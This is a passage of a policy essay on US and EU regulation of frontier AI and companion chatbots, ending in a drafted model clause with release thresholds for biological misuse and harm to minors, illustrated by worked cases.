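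The legal basis for the June order was equally uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the two models. A *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether export law covers such access, because the order targeted the models, while users of a hosted service receive only the models' outputs. The government withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

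Rejecting a new statute would leave these older powers in place. Under the July bill, the Secretary would have to send Congress any order within three days and publish final orders, which would make it harder to disguise a political grudge as a safety finding. But the president can fire the Secretary, and the Secretary could overrule the bill's AI security official. The bill also would not require the Secretary to act against a political ally's dangerous model, even after an auditor reported it. A court or an independent board would be a better check on both kinds of abuse.

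Trade secrets are easier to protect. The July bill would exempt auditors' reports from freedom-of-information requests and let developers redact the public versions. Developers could also impose security rules on auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. Leaks would still be possible, particularly because any state attorney general could request the auditors' reports. But barring auditors from keeping notes or copies would be excessive, because nobody else could then check their results.

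### State laws and federal preemption

Developers also argue that they cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, but the state laws on catastrophic risk conflict very little so far. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so a company can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest.

The objection would be more serious if states began blocking models. A company can switch off a hosted service in one state, but it cannot keep published weights out of that state, so one state's ban on open weights could affect the whole country. The Constitution might not prevent this. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on pork from cruelly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Companies that want a single national rule therefore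 need Congress to preempt state law.

As of December 2026, Congress has not preempted state laws on frontier AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot override a state law by itself.

Current proposals differ on how much they would leave to the states. The Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, whereas the three leading bills would leave stronger state laws in force. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would set "a floor – not a ceiling," according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, however, would have stopped states from requiring developers to get outside approval for catastrophic risk before releasing a model.

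ARI and the 19 organizations that joined its letter want a federal floor because they worry that Congress will trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Bullock would accept narrow preemption. For example, a federal audit requirement would replace only the state requirements that do the same thing.

A single federal decision on release makes sense for biological misuse because pathogens and downloaded weights cross state lines. This argument works only if the federal government has the power to block a model's release. The case for preempting state laws on companion chatbots is weaker, since an operator can apply different settings in different states.

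### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to stop speech before publication, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If the government blocked an open-weight release, the developer would probably argue that the same rule protects model weights.

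The closest precedents are rulings on publishing software code. In the 1990s, the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to publish its source code online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never happened. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected but said that courts must also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program for unlocking DVDs because the ban targeted the program's function.

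Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Programmers write and read source code, but a training process produces weights, and nobody can read them like a text. The judges in Bernstein expressly left open whether the machine-readable form of a program is speech, and weights resemble that form more than they resemble source code. Still, researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them, which is a way of sharing knowledge.

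If a court treated a limit on releasing model weights as a rule about what the weights do, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court used this test to uphold a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. A limit on models that reliably guide novices through making a virus could well pass, but the government would have more difficulty defending a limit on every model that discusses virology.

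A developer could reply that dangerous biological help consists of information, so the rule targets content. Courts are far more suspicious of such rules, but the government might still win. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others printed similar information, and it would probably also drop a block on model weights once someone published an equivalent model.

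The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, that a censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The Court later relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on what people say. The July FRONTIER Act might fail the Freedman test because it would bar most court challenges until a final order. Before then, a developer could challenge the law itself as unconstitutional, but perhaps could not argue that a particular order violated its free speech. Requiring a prompt court order before a ban on open weights would reduce this risk.

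### Chatbots, minors and free speech

In the *Garcia* case, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, though she allowed the company to assert its users' rights. Her ruling does not bind other judges, and the case settled before a higher court could review it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's output is speech.

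There are reasonable arguments for and against constitutional protection of chatbot output. No person chooses a chatbot's individual sentences, which weighs against protection, but developers do choose how it should generally respond, and users receive ideas from it as they would from a book. Lawmakers would be wise to write restrictions that could survive even if courts grant that protection.

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the main obstacle to banning minors from companion chatbots. The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored law. California's studies showed at best a correlation between games and aggression, and the Court wanted a direct causal link. Studies of chatbots and loneliness currently have the same weakness,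 so a ban on friendly, non-sexual companions could also fail. A state could answer that a chatbot that adapts to one child is very different from a game, and Justice Samuel Alito warned in *Brown* against assuming that new interactive technology is just like older media.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to such material and the burden on adults was incidental. The decision supports age checks for sexual roleplay. It provides much less support for the GUARD Act's broad definition of a companion, because that definition could extend age checks to ordinary conversations with general assistants, most of which minors have a right to have.

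The Supreme Court has not settled how far age checks can go beyond sexual material. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce an age-verification law for social media while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

A rule against encouraging a particular child to commit suicide should be easier to defend than a ban on companion chatbots. In 2019, Massachusetts' highest court upheld a woman's manslaughter conviction for pressuring her boyfriend to kill himself and rejected her free-speech defense. Limits on session length or push notifications are also more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban, because they apply regardless of what the chatbot says. A state would still have to show that these limits address a real problem.

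### Proportionality in the European Union

EU courts instead ask whether a restriction is proportionate. It must be suitable for a legitimate aim, no less burdensome measure would work equally well, and the burden must not be excessive compared with the aim. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but allows limits on both. Regulators can also act before the science is certain. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on using one of Pfizer's antibiotics in animal feed, although nobody had proved that this use made human infections harder to treat. The court required a scientific risk assessment and said a purely hypothetical risk was not enough. The European Commission could therefore probably restrict a model based on strong test evidence of danger, without waiting for an attack, if it explained why safeguards or vetted access would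 not suffice. Withdrawing a general assistant from everyone to protect minors would probably be disproportionate if an age limit would work.

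## A model clause for a standard release threshold

If Congress wrote a named test and a passing score into a statute, both would soon be out of date. The scores of Anthropic's models on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, rose from about 35% to 58% in little more than a year. Laws on other dangerous products usually describe the harm and leave most of the numbers to a regulator. A law on AI releases could do the same, with one procedure for every case and a separate schedule of numbers for each kind of harm.

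### Who sets the numbers in other laws

American aviation law requires the Federal Aviation Administration to set minimum safety standards but gives no failure rate. The agency's regulation for large airliners requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable," which its guidance defines as about one in a billion per flight hour. The agency can revise that guidance without an act of Congress. Drug law similarly requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, and the Food and Drug Administration decides how many trials and patients that takes.

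Congress itself set the lead limit for children's products in a 2008 law. The limit started at 600 parts per million and was to fall in steps to 100 by 2011, unless the regulator found the last step infeasible. This worked because chemists already knew how to measure lead.

The same law made a private standard mandatory for toys in general. When the standards body ASTM International revises the standard, the revision becomes binding after 180 days unless the regulator objects within the first 90. This keeps the standard current at little public cost, but manufacturers sit on the committees that write it, and a busy regulator may not object in time. For AI, where a few companies employ most of the experts, a private standard should not be binding until the regulator adopts it.

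Delegation can also make a bill easier to pass. CSIS notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have been significant obstacles to legislation. But the statute should state clearly that the agency sets the figures. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, though they still respect an explicit grant of power.

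The current federal bills delegate in different ways. Under the U.S. House's July FRONTIER Act, each auditor would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a license, so two similar models could face different tests. The regulator would review the compute and revenue thresholds every two years but could only raise them, even though training is becoming more efficient. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies specify limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep to them. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill in the U.S. Senate, officials would test models first and then use the results to recommend standards and licensing rules.

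### What AI standards contain in 2026

A regulator would find little to borrow from finished AI standards. In the European Union, the Commission asks standards bodies to write harmonized standards, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission announced the first for high-risk AI systems, EN 18286:2026, on October 19, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management, or how a company organizes its work, rather than how dangerous a model may be.

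The standards are also late. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

The separate code of practice for general-purpose models tells developers to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risk but does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and explains that nuclear and aerospace engineers can calculate risk because they can list in advance most of the ways a reactor or aircraft might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), deals with management and sets no level of danger.

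Some people also object to how standards bodies work. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more transparency in the drafting of AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Standards bodies also often sell their texts. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's highest court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in releasing harmonized standards, because they form part of EU law.

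A clause that delegates the numerical thresholds may still depend on science that has not been developed. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a proposed federal framework for basing its severe-risk evaluations and audits on methods that do not yet exist. A workable clause has to specify what happens until such methods are available.

### The common procedure

The clause below is an original illustration, not the text of any bill. It assumes an American federal law that takes effect on July 1, 2027. "The agency" means the Commerce Department for Schedule A and the Federal Trade Commission, which already enforces children's privacy law, for Schedule B.

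1. *Notice.* A covered party shall notify the agency before a release that a Schedule covers, and shall give the agency's evaluator access for testing. Moving to a wider degree of release counts as a new release.
2. *Test.* The agency shall choose the evaluator and charge the covered party for the work. The evaluator shall register its settings in advance, run the scheduled test once and report every result.
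3. *Finding.* The agency shall publish its finding by the deadline in the Schedule. If it misses the deadline, the release may go ahead unless a court grants more time.
4. *Restriction.* If the results meet the trigger, the agency shall order the mildest restriction in the Schedule that would prevent the harm. The order shall state what would lift it. It expires after 90 days, and the agency may renew it only with a new finding.
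5. *Appeal.* The covered party may appeal to a federal court, which shall rule within 14 days. The agency must prove that the results meet the trigger, and the covered party must prove that its safeguards work. An order against publishing weights expires after 14 days unless the court confirms it.
6. *New evidence.* The agency may order another test if the model, the product or the tools that people can connect to it change substantially.
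7. *Updates.* The agency may change any test, figure or date in a Schedule by regulation, after public comment. It may adopt a private standard only if anyone can read it free of charge.
8. *Expiry.* The figures in a Schedule lapse on the date it gives unless the agency renews them by regulation. After that date, the agency may restrict a release only if a court first finds that the release would materially contribute to the harm in the Schedule.

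The third rule favors the developer if the agency is slow. This is tolerable for a hosted model, which the agency can restrict later, but dangerous for open weights. The agency can therefore ask a court for more time. The fifth rule divides the burden of proof and requires a judge to review every ban on open weights quickly, which should help the law survive a free-speech challenge.

Under the eighth rule, the power survives when the figures expire but becomes slower and less predictable, so the agency and the developers would both have a reason to want new figures. If the whole power expired with the figures, an administration that disliked the law could disable it by not updating them. Nobody would have to update the figures if they stayed in force forever.

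### The two schedules

| | Schedule A: mass-casualty misuse | Schedule B: serious harm to minors |
|---|---|---|
| Covered party | The developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or trained largely on such a model's answers | The operator of a chatbot that has over 100,000 monthly users and that minors use, whatever its terms say about age |
| Harm | A biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | Suicide, self-harm or sexual exploitation of a minor |
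| Test and version | Screening: Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 edition. Fallback: Planning Trial, version 1 | Youth Crisis Test, version 1 |
| Number of trials | 322 questions, then 200 people, half of them with the model | 3,000 different conversations, of which 1,000 involve a crisis |
| Baseline | The internet without AI | None, because the limits are absolute |
| Level and confidence rule | Screening: the lower end of the 95% interval is above 22%. Trial: the model at least doubles the success rate, and the lower end of the 90% interval for the ratio is above 1 | The results do not show, with 95% confidence, that dangerous replies occur in under 0.1% of conversations and missed crises in under 5% of crises |
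| Decision-maker and deadline | Commerce Department, 30 days | Federal Trade Commission, 45 days |
| Restriction, from mild to severe | No open weights, and a public service only if 300 attempts to defeat its safeguards show, with 95% confidence, a success rate under 1%. Otherwise, vetted users only | Repair within 30 days. Then no access for minors to the failing feature. Then no access for minors at all, after a month's notice to users |
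| Appeal | Federal court, 14 days | Federal court, 14 days |
| Figures lapse | December 31, 2028 | June 30, 2029 |

The Planning Trial and the Youth Crisis Test do not exist yet. The agencies would have to build them before the law took effect.

Schedule A applies to the model because biological knowledge is in the weights. The restriction depends on the degree of release. The added harm also depends on the degree of release in the cyberattack estimates by Anterola and colleagues. The 30-day deadline matches that of the voluntary review in President Trump's June executive order, as Bloomberg Government describes it. Developers would have to wait up to a month even if the model turned out to be harmless.

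Schedule B applies to the product, so it never takes a model away from adults. An existing chatbot stays available during the test. Schedule B's figures last six months longer than Schedule A's because the behavior being tested, such as encouraging suicide, will not change as quickly as models' knowledge of biology.

The limit of 100,000 users spares hobbyists. A draft statute by Dean Ball averages monthly users over the past 12 months and combines the users of similar products and affiliated companies. Schedule B should also combine these users, since a company could otherwise stay under the limit by splitting one app into ten. But Schedule B counts users in the latest month, because a 12-month average responds slowly to growth. An app with one million, two million and three million users in its first three months would have a 12-month average of only 500,000.

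### The fallback for biology and what it costs

Nobody has a quick, validated test of whether a model helps people carry out a biological attack. A legislature could wait for such a test before restricting any model, but an attack might come first. It could also restrict every model that scores well on written tests, which would include most leading models. The fallback in Schedule A is a compromise between these two options.

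The screening test is used only to identify models that can go straight to release. Experts average about 22%, and because 322 questions leave some uncertainty, a model would need about 27% to meet the confidence rule. Most frontier models would score far higher, but a model whose developer had successfully kept virology out of its training might score below 27%.

Any other model would go to the Planning Trial. The participants would have a biology degree but no experience with dangerous pathogens, since trained people seem to gain more from current models than novices do. Each would have two days to write a laboratory plan for a harmless stand-in task and to correct errors in another plan. Half would use only the internet, with AI features blocked, and the other half would also use the model with its safeguards off. Graders who did not know the participants' groups would mark each result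 as a success or failure.

The trial would make mistakes. If 20% succeed without the model, a trial of this size would give roughly these results:

| True success rate with the model | Chance that the trial meets the trigger |
|---|---|
| 30% | 13% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 97% |

The fallback would therefore apply to a model that triples the success rate but not to half of those that exactly double it. The confidence rule matters mainly when few people succeed. If 5 of 100 succeeded without the model and 10 of 100 with it, the rate would have doubled, but the confidence interval for the ratio would be about 0.8 to 4.8, so the trigger would not apply.

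A trial that measures planning is also weak evidence of how much a model would help with work at a laboratory bench. It could flag a model that would not help anyone make a virus, or miss one that was unusually good at coaching people through practical work. Both errors would be serious, but the first would do the most harm to a developer who wants to publish weights, because no safeguard could offset the flag.

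Money is a smaller problem. If each trial cost $1 million, 15 trials a year would cost $15 million. That equals CAISI's entire current appropriation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), which is one reason to charge developers. Finding participants could be harder, because 15 separate trials would need 3,000 people with biology degrees every year. Testing five models at once against a single internet-only group would take 600 people instead of 1,000, but some developers would have to wait for the next round.

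### Why Schedule B measures replies

Schedule B measures bad replies rather than injuries because testers can count bad replies before a child gets hurt. A dangerous reply encourages or helps with suicide or self-harm, or takes part in sexual roleplay with a minor's account. A missed crisis is a conversation in which the chatbot fails to recognize that the user is in danger or to respond as clinical guidelines advise. Naming a crisis line would not be enough to pass, since people often ignore such referrals.

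The agency could build the test from Transluce's simulated users and the Youth AI Safety Institute's prompts, and have clinicians check a sample of the automated grades. The 5% limit matches the institute's 95% pass mark. In a test of 1,000 crisis conversations, a product could miss at most 38.

ChatGPT for Teens would probably fail this limit because it missed many crisis referrals in the institute's tests. Barring teenagers from a general assistant might leave some of them with nobody to ask, so Schedule B starts with a 30-day repair order.

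The figures of 0.1% and 5% are judgments. A company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about suicide, because an unhelpful refusal counts as a missed crisis.

### A hosted frontier model with strong safeguards

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new frontier model to the public as a hosted service. It scores 58% on the screening test. In the Planning Trial, 22 of 100 people succeed without the model and 51 of 100 with it. The ratio is 2.3, with a 90% interval of about 1.6 to 3.3, so the results meet the trigger.

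The evaluator's specialists then try 300 times to bypass the safeguards and get dangerous biological help, and they fail every time. This is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is under 1%. The developer may offer the hosted model to the public but may not publish the weights. If one attempt had succeeded, the upper limit on that rate would have been about 1.6%, and only vetted users would have had access to the model.

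This result is too lenient toward patient attackers. If the true success rate were 0.5%, the safeguards would have about a 22% chance of passing the test. An attacker who then tried 100 times would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who found a reliable method could also share it with others.

The clause should therefore require the developer to suspend a user after a few blocked attempts and to show that the person cannot easily open another account. If the limit were five attempts, the attacker's chance of success would fall to about 2.5%. The developer should also have to report any method that reliably defeats its safeguards, so that the agency can order a new test under the sixth rule.

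### The same model as open weights

If the developer asks to publish the same weights, it does not need a new Planning Trial, because the earlier trial already tested the model without its safeguards. The agency orders the developer not to publish, and a court has to confirm the order within 14 days. The developer can keep hosting the model.

The outcome is reasonable while no comparable weights are public. But the current gap is about three months, so a foreign developer might publish a comparable model around the time the first order expires. The clause as drafted has no rule for this situation.

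An amendment could let the agency lift the order if the developer shows that equivalent weights are already public. The Planning Trial is too small to establish equivalence. If 46 of 100 people succeeded with the public model and 51 of 100 with the blocked one, the true success rate with the public model could plausibly be anywhere from 17 percentage points lower to 7 points higher than with the blocked one. To show reliably that two equally helpful models are within 10 points of each other, the evaluator would need about 430 people for each model.

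For this comparison, the amendment should instead accept automated tests with detailed biology questions. Both models can answer thousands of questions in a day, and evaluators can give them the same tools. These tests can't measure how much either model helps a person, but they are much better for comparing the models' biological knowledge. If the agency lifted the order, it would still have to publish how far both models exceeded the original baseline.

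### A companion app on a small model

A hypothetical app offers romantic and friendly characters to two million monthly users, including 600,000 aged 13 to 17. It runs on a model with 8 billion weights whose training took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Schedule A does not apply, but Schedule B does because it has no compute threshold. The operator could not avoid Schedule B by writing "adults only" in its terms.

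In the test, the app gives 12 dangerous replies in 3,000 conversations (0.4%) and misses 600 of 1,000 crises. The operator gets 30 days to fix the app. It adds a filter for sexual content on minors' accounts and sends conversations about suicide to a better model. In a second test, the app gives no dangerous replies and misses 31 crises, so it passes.

The repairs would prevent a good deal of harm, but passing the test does not make the app safe. If 6,000 real conversations a month resembled those in the test, the old app would have given about 24 dangerous replies a month, and the repaired one might still give up to six.

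More seriously, Schedule B does not cover harm that builds up slowly. The repaired app might still keep a lonely teenager talking for four hours a day, and the test would not detect this. Researchers have not established a level of use or attachment at which a chatbot becomes harmful, so a numerical limit would be a guess.

A better amendment would make operators collect the missing evidence. If minors used an app for more than an hour a day on average, the operator would have to give a randomly chosen half of them a stricter time limit for six months. Independent researchers would measure loneliness, sleep and self-harm in both groups. The agency could add a figure to Schedule B if the results supported one. During the trial, the other half would keep using an app that may be hurting them without the stricter limit, as all of them would if there were no amendment.

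### A small biology model

Suppose a university laboratory plans to publish a protein-design model with 2 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of biological sequences. Training therefore took about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of the threshold in Schedule A. Specialists believe the model could help an experienced team make a known virus more dangerous.

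The laboratory would not have to notify anyone. Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover this model would also cover thousands of harmless ones, and the tests still would not work, because a protein model can't answer written questions about virology.

The clause therefore needs a different scope rule for biological design models, based on their training data or purpose. It could cover models trained on detailed data about how changes to a listed pathogen affect its ability to spread or cause disease. Most protein models would remain exempt. To test a covered model, the evaluator would compare two groups of trained biologists. One group would use the model along with a general-purpose AI that could operate it, and the other would use older design tools. Both groups would work only on harmless stand-ins.

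Few people have the skills to take part in such a trial, so the first version of the clause would probably have to rely on a panel of experts instead of a numerical threshold. The mildest restriction would be access through an institution that verifies its users' identities. Even this would burden university scientists, who rarely have compliance staff and who publish models so that others can reproduce their work. The government, not the laboratory, should pay for the panel's reviews.

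A new design tool could also change the result for the hosted frontier model. If the two together helped people much more than either did alone, the agency could use the sixth rule to retest the frontier model with the tool connected.

### One harm figure for everything

A law could replace both schedules with a single number. The current American threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident would never apply to the companion app.

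The threshold could instead be 50 expected deaths a year from any cause. For biology, the agency would then have to guess, because no existing test can distinguish a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people from a one-in-100,000 chance. The higher chance amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, so the agency would block the model, while the lower amounts to 10, so the agency would allow it.

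For chatbots, the same figure would mostly measure how many users a service has, as would any limit on total deaths. A single figure is simple to write, but an agency would still need separate tests to apply it, so its regulations would repeat most of the two schedules.

### A general "unreasonable risk" standard

The other simple option is to forbid any release that poses an unreasonable risk, as California's SB 1047 would have done. This standard could apply to all four cases, including the biology model that the first draft of the clause misses, and it doesn't go out of date.

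American chemical law shows how slowly such a standard can work. A 1976 statute let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. A court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned the last kind of asbestos still in use. The process took this long even though scientists had much better evidence about asbestos than they have about any AI model.

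A general standard also gives officials a lot of freedom. *RTFB* describes an earlier AI bill under which officials would have granted permits by judging applications holistically against a set of rubrics. The bill's reviewer, thezvi, thought much of it needed to be more specific. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* quotes another bill that would have treated a model as "high-concern" merely for having capabilities "at or very near the frontier of AI development." Under that wording, a company could face restrictions because its model was new, without any evidence of a particular danger.

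| Case | Two schedules, as first drafted | 50 deaths or injuries in one incident | "Unreasonable risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | Released with safeguards | Depends on how likely officials think an attack is | Depends on the official or judge |
| Same model as open weights | Blocked for 90 days at a time | Probably blocked, if officials accept the tests | Probably blocked, after a dispute |
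| Companion app | Repaired, or closed to minors | Never covered | Could be restricted, after a dispute |
| Small biology model | Missed | Covered, if the law has no compute threshold | Could be restricted, after a dispute |

The general standard handles new dangers better than the schedules do, so it would be useful as a backup that only a court could apply. The agency could ask a judge to delay a release for 30 days if it had specific evidence of a grave harm that neither schedule covered, and it would have to propose a new schedule before asking for an extension. A judge could then delay the biology model while the agency wrote a suitable test, and developers of other models would still know which figures applied to them.
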